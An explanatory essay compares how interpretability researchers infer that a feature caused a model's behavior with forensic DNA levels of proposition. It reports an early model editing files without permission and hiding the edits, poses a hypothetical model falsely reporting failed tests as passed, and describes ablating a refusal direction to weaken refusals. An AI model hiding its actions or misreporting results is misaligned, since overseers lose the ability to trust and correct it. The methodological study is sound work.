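# Detecting a representation in an AI model and showing that it caused a behavior

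## The question, and how a model's internals are read and changed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Much of this work produces detectors. Researchers find a pattern of numbers that tends to appear when a language model deals with some concept, such as harm or deception. They name the pattern after the concept, then check for it while the model does other things.

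In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported one such case in the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model edited files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history. Detectors for concealment were active as it did so. Anthropic took this activity as a sign that the model was aware that its actions were deceptive. Does the activity show that a representation of concealment caused the model to hide the edits?

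An active detector is evidence that the model's internal numbers carry information about concealment, or about something that usually accompanies it. By itself, it does not show that this information helped produce the hidden edit. To show that, researchers must change the information in that episode and compare the model's behavior with and without the change. A claim that the model intended to deceive needs still more evidence. Forensic scientists similarly distinguish whose DNA is on a knife from who used the knife.

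A detector can be active simply because the model is processing text that involves the concept. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline discards groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. Similarly, a model editing a change history is handling text about hidden changes, so a detector for that concept could be active whatever caused the edit.

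### How a transformer turns text into activations

The language models behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions to each position's vector, with weights that depend on the text. The second, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately.

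Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, if $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The equations leave out a rescaling step.) It follows that the vector at any layer is the original token vector $h_0$ plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far:

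$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\bigr).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Layers affect one another through it. Whatever layer 5 adds is available to layer 6 and also to layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds, so experimenters can interfere with a run halfway through and observe the consequences. An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the text. Most of the refusal experiments use activations from the residual stream.

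After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. A refusal therefore takes many passes through the network. Experimenters often simplify by looking only at the first token of the reply, since many refusals begin with "I", as in "I am sorry". Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this measure in part of their work but regard it as a proxy for a behavior that extends over many tokens.

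### Why researchers treat concepts as directions

Most concepts don't have their own neuron, a single slot in one of these lists of numbers. Single neurons respond to several kinds of features, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network encodes more concepts than its vectors have slots, so concepts share slots and each has a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons responded to mixed concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

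A direction here is a vector $r$ of length 1. The projection $r \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along that direction, and is computed by multiplying the two lists slot by slot and adding the products. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, that someone has labeled with a concept. If a direction's label is right, a large projection onto it means that the concept is strongly present. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is also causally relevant to the concept. The looser definition is safer when the causal role is in dispute.

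Refusal is among the best-studied examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked with 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean activation (harmful)} - \text{mean activation (harmless)}.$$

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and each position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that changed refusal best when removed or added, with little other change in behavior. Those tests justify the name "refusal direction". The data only contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, so without the tests the vector could just as well represent harm. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) did much the same subtraction in another model and called the result a "harm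 axis".

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple classifiers and simple additions to activations often work, which supports the hypothesis, but researchers have also found features that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear steps. A single English word, such as "refusal", also does not always correspond to a single direction in the network. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a human being. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where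 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For refusal, they would record the activation at the end of many prompts, note whether the model then refused, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for refusals and negative otherwise. If the probe beats a stated baseline on new prompts, the property is decodable. The baseline matters because a probe can beat it even with low accuracy. Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe to tell which of six languages a text was in, and its accuracy fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, still well above the 17% expected from guessing.

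A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

The $v_i$ are the dictionary's directions, most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum does not capture. Nobody chooses the features in advance, and the labels are added afterwards, often by a language model that summarizes the texts on which a feature is most active. To find features associated with refusal, Joad and colleagues counted how often each one was active on harmful requests that the model refused and on benign requests that it answered, then ranked the features by the difference.

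Probes and SAEs are used to read a model's activations without changing them, so they show only that some property goes together with some activation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. Barez and colleagues apply this to deception, saying that after a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it was a false alarm. An intervention changes the activations while the model runs, usually through ablation, activation patching or steering. Experimenters often use an SAE to find the feature they change.

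Ablation removes a component or feature during a run by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. To zero out a direction $r$ of length 1, we subtract the part of the activation $x$ that lies along $r$, which gives $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction made chat models refuse harmful requests much less often.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run. Yeo and colleagues illustrate it with two requests that differ in one word. One asks for the steps required to build a bomb, and the model's refusal starts with "I". The other asks for the steps required to build a cake, and the reply starts with "Here". The experimenter runs the bomb request up to some layer, swaps in the activations from the cake request, lets the run continue, and computes $P(\text{Here}) - P(\text{I})$ for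 the first token of the reply. The more this number rises, the more the activations at that layer matter for the refusal.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $r$ to the activations $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction while Gemma 7B was responding to a request for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model somewhat, so a careful experiment also tries a random direction of the same size.

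### Correlation and confounding inside a network

Observation can mislead even when the detector is accurate and the test set is large. Suppose an early layer computes $X$, whether a request is harmful. $X$ feeds a signal $S$ in a middle layer, which researchers have found with a probe and named "refusal". $X$ also feeds the output by a separate route, and $S$ has no effect on the output whatsoever. Let half of all requests be harmful, let $S$ agree with $X$ nine times in ten, and let the model's decision to refuse agree with $X$ nine times in ten as well, with independent errors. Then

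$$P(\text{refuse} \mid S=1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82, \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid S=0) = 0.18.$$

On these figures $S$ looks like an excellent explanation of refusal. But if the researchers set $S$ by hand and leave $X$ alone, nothing happens:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid do(S=1)) = P(\text{refuse} \mid do(S=0)) = 0.5.$$

The notation $do(S=1)$ means that an experimenter set $S$ to 1 rather than just observing that value. $X$ is a confounder, a common cause of the signal and the behavior, and it produces all of the correlation between them. More data would only make the estimate of 0.82 more precise. In the file-editing case, the model's representation of the task so far could act as $X$, affecting both the concealment detector and the next command.

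Real networks do have early harm signals that feed later refusal signals. Yeo and colleagues sorted SAE features in two models into a harm group and a refusal group, then suppressed the harm features. The activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed randomly chosen features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" also dropped. These results are consistent with the harm features acting on the output through the refusal features, but the harm features might instead feed the refusal features and the output separately, as in the invented example. Only changing the refusal features while holding the harm features fixed can distinguish the two possibilities. Yeo and colleagues also did this and found that it affected the models' refusals, so in these two models the refusal features seem to be a step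 between the harm features and the refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan's result was closer to the invented example. They studied Sarvam-30B, which handles English and the major Indian languages. They built a refusal axis by comparing activations from replies that refused and replies that complied, and it tracked refusal cleanly. However, adding it to the activations produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. When they instead added the harm axis in an earlier layer, at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had otherwise complied with. Adding a random direction of the same size led it to refuse about 13%. They conclude that the earlier harm representation drives refusal. The 65% figure is reasonably solid, with a confidence interval from 50% to 78%. The negative result for the refusal axis is much weaker, because it comes from five trials in one model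 and adding the axis at a different layer or strength might produce refusals.

If a model refuses when an experimenter forces $S$ to a high value, $S$ can produce refusals, but in an ordinary run it may never get large enough to matter. Joad and colleagues present their steering and ablation experiments as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and they do not claim to have shown that it normally mediates refusal.

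## How forensic science separates source, activity and offence

A DNA profile from a knife handle can show whose DNA is there, but a court usually needs to know what that person did with the knife and whether it was a crime. In 1998 the forensic scientists Cook, Evett, Jackson, Jones and Lambert published a hierarchy that keeps these questions apart. It sorts propositions, which are competing statements about what happened. A scientist assumes each one in turn when evaluating a finding. As Meakin, Kokshoorn and colleagues (2020) recount in *Evaluating Forensic DNA evidence*, the hierarchy began with three levels (source, activity and offence), and forensic geneticists later added a sub-source level for DNA. An invented stabbing gives one pair of propositions at each level:

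| Level | Prosecution's proposition | Defense's proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-source | The DNA on the handle came from Mr. A. | The DNA came from an unknown person. |
| Source | The blood on the handle came from Mr. A. | The blood came from an unknown person. |
| Activity | Mr. A stabbed the victim with the knife. | Mr. A only cut bread with the knife, and someone else stabbed the victim. |
| Offence | Mr. A murdered the victim. | Mr. A stabbed the victim in self-defense. |

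DNA needs a level below source because Mr. A's DNA can be on a bloodstained handle even if the blood is not his. He may have touched the handle and left other cells there. At the offence level, at the top of the table, the two sides may agree about the act and disagree only about its legal meaning. Kicking someone can be lawful in some contexts, as the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science points out in *Activity level propositions*. *Evaluation of forensic genetics findings given activity level propositions* (Taylor, Kokshoorn and Biedermann, 2018) lists intent, premeditation, excuses and justifications among the things that an offence adds to an activity.

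### What a likelihood ratio measures

Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the finding if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the competing one is true:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_p, I)}{\Pr(E \mid H_d, I)}$$

Here $E$ is the finding, $H_p$ the prosecution's proposition, $H_d$ the defense's, and $I$ the relevant circumstances of the case. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's proposition, a ratio below 1 supports the defense's, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither. Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, give an example in which the prosecution alleges that two people had sex and the defense says they only had social contact. If the probability of recovering the observed quantity of DNA is 0.6 on the first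 account and 0.01 on the second, the ratio is 60.

This does not make the prosecution's account 60 times more probable than the defense's. That depends on everything else the court knows, such as alibis and witness statements. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\Pr(H_p \mid E, I)}{\Pr(H_d \mid E, I)} = LR \times \frac{\Pr(H_p \mid I)}{\Pr(H_d \mid I)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence puts the odds of the prosecution's account being true at 1 to 1,000. A ratio of 60 raises them to 60 to 1,000, a probability of about 6%. If the other evidence had made the two accounts equally probable, the same DNA result would raise the probability of the prosecution's account to about 98%. The scientist has examined only the DNA, so she reports how probable the finding would be if each account were true and leaves the probability of the accounts to the court.

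Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the probability of the evidence if an explanation is true with the probability that the explanation is true given the evidence. The Forensic Institute, which sells expert opinions on DNA evidence, illustrates the difference with a Christmas tree decorated overnight. A child suggests that fairies did it. The tree would certainly be decorated if they had, but that doesn't make fairies a probable cause.

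Experts make the same mistake in court. In the British appeal *R v Tsekiri*, an expert gave evidence that the defendant's DNA was on a door handle probably because he had touched it. Gill, Hicks and colleagues (2020) object to this wording in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, guidelines from an international group of DNA experts. The wording gives the probability of an activity, which nobody can work out from the DNA alone.

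### Why a ratio does not carry over to a higher level

Gill and colleagues recommend making the level of the propositions clear in every report. They also rule out carry-over, which means using a ratio calculated at one level as the strength of the evidence at a higher level. Carry-over can cause a large error, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A laboratory recovers a full DNA profile from a knife handle. It matches Mr. A, and one unrelated person in a billion would have the same profile. If the DNA is his, a match is certain. The sub-source ratio is therefore

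$$LR_{\text{sub-source}} = \frac{1}{10^{-9}} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000.$$

Now suppose both sides agree that Mr. A often cooked with this knife. The prosecution says he also stabbed the victim with it, and the defense says he did not. In experiments, laboratories recover a user's DNA from the handle 80% of the time after cooking and 84% of the time after cooking and stabbing. Then

$$LR_{\text{activity}} = \frac{0.84}{0.80} = 1.05.$$

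The match is still overwhelming evidence that the DNA is Mr. A's, but it is almost useless for deciding whether he stabbed anyone. The DNA is his under both accounts, so the one-in-a-billion figure no longer affects the calculation.

The activity ratio is also much smaller when the defendant denies having touched the knife at all. Say Mr. A lives with the knife's owner, so his DNA could have reached the handle on someone else's hands. Let $t$ be the probability of recovering his DNA if he did the stabbing, $t'$ the probability of recovering it if he did not, and $\gamma$ the probability that a stranger's DNA would match his by chance. If we consider only whether a matching profile is present,

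$$LR_{\text{activity}} \approx \frac{t}{t' + \gamma}.$$

With $t = 0.6$, $t' = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 10^{-9}$, the ratio is about 30. A better DNA test that reduced $\gamma$ to one in a trillion would leave the ratio at about 30, because the rarity of the profile hardly matters once innocent transfer is much more common than a chance match. Since $t$ cannot exceed 1, the ratio can never be more than $1/t'$, which is 50 here.

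Published ratios are consistent with this. Meakin and colleagues write that sub-source ratios commonly reach the billions. The activity-level ratios they collect from several studies range from 0.22 to 5 in a burglary scenario, and from 0.1 to 17 for whether someone had worn a pair of underpants or only touched them. In a simplified robbery, the ratios for whether the suspect had tied a cable tie around the victim's wrists or only handled it earlier range from 62 to 287.5. Most of these concern a single DNA finding, so a case with several independent findings could produce a higher ratio.

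Many laboratories translate ratios into words. On a European scale that Gill and colleagues reproduce, a ratio between 10 and 100 is "moderate support" and one over a million is "extremely strong support". In the invented case, a juror who hears "extremely strong support" for the DNA being Mr. A's and applies the phrase to the stabbing would overstate the evidence by a factor of tens of millions or more.

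### Transfer, persistence, recovery and background

To calculate an activity-level ratio, a scientist needs the probability that DNA would move onto the object during the alleged activity (transfer), stay there until the police collect the object (persistence), and be captured in the laboratory's sample (recovery). She also needs to know what DNA would be there without that activity. Gill and colleagues divide this into background DNA, which comes from unknown people and activities, and prevalent DNA, which comes from people with a known reason to be there, such as the wearer of a shirt.

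Taylor and colleagues show how transfer enters the calculation with an example from Evett and Weir, in which the accused has blood on his clothing. Let $T$ mean that the victim's blood moved onto the attacker's clothing. Leaving out the known genotypes and the circumstances $I$, the top half of the ratio is

$$\Pr(E \mid H_p) = \Pr(E \mid T, H_p)\Pr(T \mid H_p) + \Pr(E \mid \text{not } T, H_p)\Pr(\text{not } T \mid H_p).$$

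The first term covers blood that got onto the attacker's clothing during the stabbing, and the second covers a stabbing that left no blood on the attacker, whose clothing was stained in some other way. The scientist then calculates the denominator of the ratio the same way, assuming the defense's proposition is true.

The probabilities ideally come from experiments in which the researchers know what happened. Gill and colleagues describe the cable-tie experiments, which four laboratories carried out with different chemical methods and instruments. The prosecution's proposition was that the suspect had tied the cable tie. On the defense's, an unknown person had tied it and the suspect had touched it a week before. The finding was a profile that matched the suspect, with no sign of anyone else. The ratio was

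$$LR = \frac{r}{r_0\, r'},$$

where $r$ is the probability of recovering the suspect's DNA if he tied the cable tie, $r'$ the probability if he only touched it a week earlier, and $r_0$ the probability that the real offender left no DNA that the laboratory could recover. The defense's account needs both $r'$ and $r_0$: the suspect's DNA had to last a week, and the offender's had to go undetected. The ratios ranged from about 60 to 290 across the laboratories. That is close agreement given how much their methods differed, and Gill and colleagues take it as a reason for other laboratories to use the data.

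Common sense is a poor substitute for such experiments. Meakin and colleagues cite a study in which the length of a handshake, from 1 to 60 seconds, made very little difference to the amount of DNA left, though one might expect a longer touch to leave more. The last person to handle an object is also not always the main contributor to the DNA on it.

### The Knox, Scott and Jama cases

Amanda Knox, an American student in Italy, was tried for the murder of her flatmate, Meredith Kercher. The prosecution alleged that she had used a knife found in a cutlery drawer at her boyfriend's apartment. Both sides accepted that Knox regularly cooked there and that her DNA was on the handle. The judges at the first trial convicted her, reasoning that the DNA more likely came from holding the knife "to strike" than from cutting food. A later court reversed their decision. Gill and colleagues argue that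 stabbing and cutting leave indistinguishable DNA results on a handle, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. The judges were therefore wrong to count the DNA as support for the prosecution, since it was about equally likely under both accounts.

Other findings on the knife could discriminate between the accounts. Tests found no blood, and there were clean starch grains on the blade, although starch is highly absorbent. The prosecution answered that someone had cleaned the knife with bleach, and the defense replied that bleach would have removed the DNA as well. Gill and colleagues work through the negative blood test. Let $r_0$ now be the probability that a laboratory would find no blood from the victim after a stabbing and a cleaning with bleach, and $b_0$ the probability that there was no blood on the knife for unrelated reasons. Then

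$$LR = \frac{r_0\, b_0}{b_0} = r_0.$$

Cleaning sometimes fails, so $r_0$ is less than 1 and the negative test supports the defense. Nobody has good data on $r_0$, so we don't know how strong that support is. If bleach removed detectable blood 95% of the time, the ratio would be 0.95 and the test would barely support the defense.

Adam Scott and Farah Jama were the victims of a different error. Scott spent months in custody, charged with a rape in Manchester, England, after a laboratory reused a plastic tray that had his DNA on it. An Australian court convicted Jama of rape, and he spent over a year in prison before it emerged that his DNA had probably contaminated the woman's samples at the clinic that took them. In both cases the DNA did belong to the man, and the sub-source ratio was huge. But that ratio measured how rare the profile was and gave no information about how the DNA had got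 into the sample. Gill and colleagues count both cases as miscarriages of justice in which people carried the value of the DNA result over to the source level or even to the offence.

### Fallacies and misleading propositions

Meakin and colleagues name two errors in which people carry an opinion from one level over to another. The *source level fallacy* is treating an opinion about whose DNA it is as an opinion about whose blood, semen or saliva it is. The *activity level fallacy* is treating an opinion about the DNA or the body fluid as an opinion about what someone did.

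The lower step, from the DNA to the body fluid, is sometimes justified. If a pool of blood beside a body yields one person's full profile, a scientist can reasonably assume that the DNA came from the blood, as long as she states the assumption. She cannot assume this with a faint or mixed stain. Tests for body fluids can also give false positives. One test that laboratories commonly describe as confirming human blood also reacts to blood from ferrets and other primates. Even a correct positive result doesn't show whose blood it is. Gill and colleagues cite work in which old blood still tested positive after its DNA had degraded, so if someone else had recently touched the stain, the laboratory could wrongly link that person's DNA to the blood.

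Carelessly worded propositions can hide a jump between levels. Gill and colleagues take an example from Evett and others, the proposition that "The suspect has recently been in contact with Ms. Y." "Contact" could mean unbuttoning her blouse or brushing past her in the street, and "recently" could mean anything from minutes to days. If the alternative is that he has not recently been in contact with her, the likelihood ratio is the same as at the sub-source level. Forensic scientists call these pseudo-activity propositions, because they sound like activities but don't specify one. They can be avoided by stating what each side alleges, for instance that the suspect unbuttoned her blouse on the day of the assault, or that he brushed against her in the street four days before. The scientist can then ask how much DNA each of these would leave. If the alleged acts or times are very similar, the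 ratio will be near 1, and the court will have to rely on other evidence.

Explanations also differ from propositions. People think of an explanation after seeing the result, to account for it, so the result is certain or nearly certain if the explanation is true. One example is "the DNA could have got there by secondary transfer", meaning through an intermediate person or object. The statements "his DNA got onto the handle when he stabbed the victim" and "his DNA got onto the handle when he cut bread" both already contain the finding. If we assume that the laboratory recovers any DNA that is there, the finding has probability 1 under either statement, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the experiments show. The proper propositions are "he stabbed the victim" and "he only cut bread". Biedermann and colleagues think explanations are useful during an investigation, when the police are still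 looking for leads. In court, a list of possible explanations leaves the jury to guess how much each one matters.

### The dispute over activity-level testimony

Many forensic scientists are reluctant to evaluate DNA results at the activity level, mainly because they lack data. The Forensic Institute argues that the required probabilities are unknowable in most cases because they depend on the object's whole history, including who touched it, who touched those people, and where it had been. It also objects that some experts invent a proposition for a defendant who has declined to comment.

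Biedermann and colleagues reply that no scientific experiment reproduces every feature of the case to which people later apply it. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs that researchers tested on other patients. Details unknown in the case, such as how hard an attacker gripped, also vary within the experiments, so the spread of the results reflects them. Results that vary widely can still help distinguish between two accounts. In one set of experiments, breaking a window left between 44 and 241 glass fragments on the breaker, whereas surveys of people who had not broken windows generally found 0 to 2 matching fragments on their sweaters. Finding 80 fragments on a suspect would therefore strongly favor the account that the suspect broke the window.

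The glass example is favorable because the two ranges are far apart. For small traces of DNA, the ranges often overlap, and a scientist may have no study that resembles the case. Taylor and colleagues rank the options for such cases, starting with the best, which is to run experiments that mimic the case. The next best is to use similar published studies and state how they differ, followed by trying a range of plausible values to see how much the ratio changes, and then relying on documented expert knowledge. The last resort is to decline to give an evaluation. Expert knowledge is the easiest option to abuse. Meakin and colleagues report that in *R v Weller*, a 2010 English appeal about DNA under a man's fingernails, the judges preferred the prosecution scientist's casework experience to the experimental data that the defense had put forward. Casework experience is weak support because in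 most cases the scientist never learns for certain how the DNA got there.

The Forensic Institute has a good case against confident numbers with little behind them, but that case does not justify retreating to the sub-source level, which some regard as safe. Biedermann and colleagues answer that this is safe for the scientist but not for the defendant, because the jury still has to decide what the DNA implies about the activity, and the only number it has heard is in the billions. If the scientist has no basis for assigning the finding different probabilities under the two accounts, they want her to report that it does not discriminate between them. Taylor and colleagues go further and say that a scientist who cannot evaluate a dispute about activity should ideally give no sub-source evaluation either, though they concede that this is hard to put into practice.

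Some lawyers and judges object that propositions such as "he stabbed the victim" are too close to the ultimate issue, which is for the court to decide. Biedermann and colleagues respond that the scientist takes no view on whether he did. She takes the proposition from the parties, assumes it for the calculation, and reports on the DNA. The Forensic Institute overstates this point when it complains that such testimony provides no information about which account is true. By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio other than 1 should change the court's odds, although it cannot determine them on its own. The same complaint would apply to sub-source ratios, which courts routinely accept. The worry that jurors will misunderstand is better founded. Biedermann and colleagues themselves call the distinction "very subtle" and accept that a listener may mistake a low probability of the finding for a low probability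 of the defense's account.

Hunt (2025), in *Activity Level Testimony in U.S. Courts*, raises a newer objection based on American law. Hunt, who works at the FBI Laboratory and writes in a personal capacity, accepts that the method is logically sound but argues that judges would have to exclude it in most cases. Experts may assume facts without asserting them, provided that other evidence in the trial supports those facts. A prosecution expert needs a defense proposition for the denominator of the ratio. In a robbery case, it might be that the defendant had recently greeted the victim with a hand on her shoulder. But the defense does not have to reveal its account before the trial, and the prosecution cannot call the defendant to testify, so there is often no evidence of a greeting. If the defense objects, the judge must then exclude the proposition, and the expert cannot calculate the ratio.

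Biedermann and colleagues wrote nine years earlier and do not address this. They advise making every effort to learn each side's position, which does not help when one side is entitled to stay silent. Hunt's argument is persuasive for American prosecutions, but it matters less where experts can ask both parties for their accounts before a trial. However, Hunt suggests instead refining the informal testimony that American courts already hear, in which an expert gives an opinion about an activity in light of the evidence. Gill and colleagues criticized something similar in *Tsekiri*. The ratio is more careful than such an opinion, so a court that admitted only the opinion would be excluding the better evidence of the two.

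Recent guidance has not settled the matter. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (June 2025), an international standard whose fourth part deals with interpretation, applies to every forensic discipline and covers opinions based on human judgment as well as those from statistical models. ISO labels its annex on the likelihood ratio "informative", which means that the annex adds no requirements. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) goes further and calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct one. In the United States, a review panel for OSAC, a body that develops forensic standards, recommended moving activity and crime propositions from a draft on DNA testimony to a separate document, partly because research was lacking for many of the conclusions experts might draw. In *Reporting the value of biological findings given activity level propositions* (2025), Buckleton, Taylor and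 colleagues compare the published recommendations and also note concern about testimony without a proper foundation.

Claims about a neural network can be sorted into levels too, from whether researchers can read a property from its activations to whether the model acted with intent.

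## Matching levels for claims about a neural network

Suppose a company asks a language model to repair a program, run the tests and report the result. Two tests fail, but the model reports that everything passed. Researchers find in the saved activations that a feature labeled "deception" was strongly active while the model wrote its report. They could make at least five claims based on this finding, each with its own alternative explanation.

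| Level | Claim | Competing proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A probe can predict from the activations whether a report is deceptive, better than a stated baseline. | On new reports, the probe does no better than the baseline. |
| Identity | The feature stands for deception. | The feature stands for something that often accompanies deception, such as failed tests. |
| Effect | Over a stated set of tasks, changing the feature changes how often the model reports falsely. | Changing the feature makes no more difference than an equally large change in a random direction. |
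| Contribution | The feature helped produce this false report. | The feature played no part in this report. The model misread the test log, for example. |
| Intent | The model reported falsely, knowing that its users or developers did not want it to. | The model made a mistake, or took a false report to be what they wanted. |

The readability and identity claims correspond roughly to the sub-source and source levels in forensic science. A laboratory can know whose DNA is on a handle without knowing whether it came from the blood. Similarly, researchers can show that a feature in a model's activations predicts deception without knowing what it represents.

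The identity claim is harder to establish than its forensic counterpart because a label depends on the examples researchers compared. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that interpretability should adopt the language of causal inference, illustrate the problem with honesty and formality. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that fits the label "honesty" fits "formality" just as well. Only examples that separate the two, such as formal lies, can show which label is right. In the invented case, if every deceptive report in the researchers' data followed a failed test, their "deception" feature might track failure instead.

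### Why the activity level splits in two

Forensic scientists have one activity level, and its propositions concern a single event, but evaluating them also takes general data on DNA transfer. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, a study modeled on Idaho v. Bryan C. Kohberger, opens with an example in which your DNA is on the handle of a knife at the scene of a stabbing. One side says you stabbed the victim, and the other says you shook hands with the person who did. Experiments can measure how often DNA from a handshake ends up on a handle, but they can't show whether you shook anyone's hand.

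Forensic casework doesn't need a separate level for general data, because they are an input to the likelihood ratio. In interpretability, general data are often the main result. Researchers report that removing a direction lowers the refusal rate over a test set, and readers may then take this as an explanation of one particular refusal. Separating effect claims from contribution claims guards against this mistake.

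Suppose researchers ablate the "deception" feature in 200 tasks on which the model had reported falsely, and 60 of the reports become truthful, while ablating random directions changes none of them. This is good evidence that the feature has an effect, but if all we know about another false report is that it resembles these 200, the probability that ablation would have made it truthful is only about 30%. An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individual reports. If ablation made 20 false reports truthful and 20 truthful reports false, the overall rate of false reports would not change, even though the feature had affected 40 reports.

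An effect claim can also be true when the identity claim is false. For example, strengthening the feature might produce more false reports because it makes the model careless with test logs. A claim at one of the five levels therefore does not always require the claim at the level before it. Showing that a representation of deception produced the false report requires separate evidence for both the identity claim and the contribution claim.

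### The levels sort propositions, not methods

It would be convenient to give each method its own level, with probes for readability and ablation for effects. However, the levels sort propositions, and researchers can evaluate any finding given any pair of them. A probe reading can bear on a contribution claim, though often only weakly. Imagine a collection of false reports whose causes researchers have already established by intervening. The detector was active in 95% of those to which the feature had contributed. It was also active in 60% of the others, because there too the model was reading about failed tests. For a new false report, an active detector gives

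$$LR = \frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6,$$

which hardly favors contribution. An inactive detector gives $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$, or eight to one against it. On these figures the probe is more useful for ruling a feature out than for showing that it contributed.

A more detailed reading of a feature may better support a claim about what the feature did. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* describes a case in which the question was whether someone had habitually worn a scarf. The scientist knew that a DNA profile matched, but she could not give a robust likelihood ratio for habitual wear because she had no information on how much DNA there was or how it was distributed over the scarf. Activity-level evaluations generally draw on such details, according to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*. For a feature, the corresponding details would be how strongly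 it was active and at which tokens. Timing alone can rule out a feature as a cause, because a transformer's later positions cannot affect its earlier ones. For example, a feature that became active only after the model had written "passed" did not help produce that word.

Not every purpose requires a causal claim. *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* advises experts to find out what the recipient needs before choosing a calculation. In its burglary example, police find a large, fresh bloodstain at the point of entry, and the suspect says he has never been there. Propositions about whose blood it is are adequate in this case because the court is unlikely to misinterpret them. Similarly, a company that uses a detector only to pick transcripts for human review needs a readability claim that holds on new transcripts. If it wants to prevent false reports by suppressing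 the feature, it needs an effect claim. An incident report that explains why the model misled a customer needs a contribution claim.

### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs, called association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal. Let $h$ be a model's representation at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies.

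On the association rung, researchers ask whether $h$ predicts refusal ($p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

To intervene, researchers replace $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that they have found the only refusal mechanism, since other routes may produce refusals too, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

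A counterfactual question concerns one run. A particular prompt $x_0$ has jailbroken the model, with activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$. Researchers look for a value $\tilde h$ that would have made the model refuse this same prompt:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1.$$

If they find one, the finding applies to that run. Extending it to other prompts would require a structural model, which describes how the relevant variables depend on one another.

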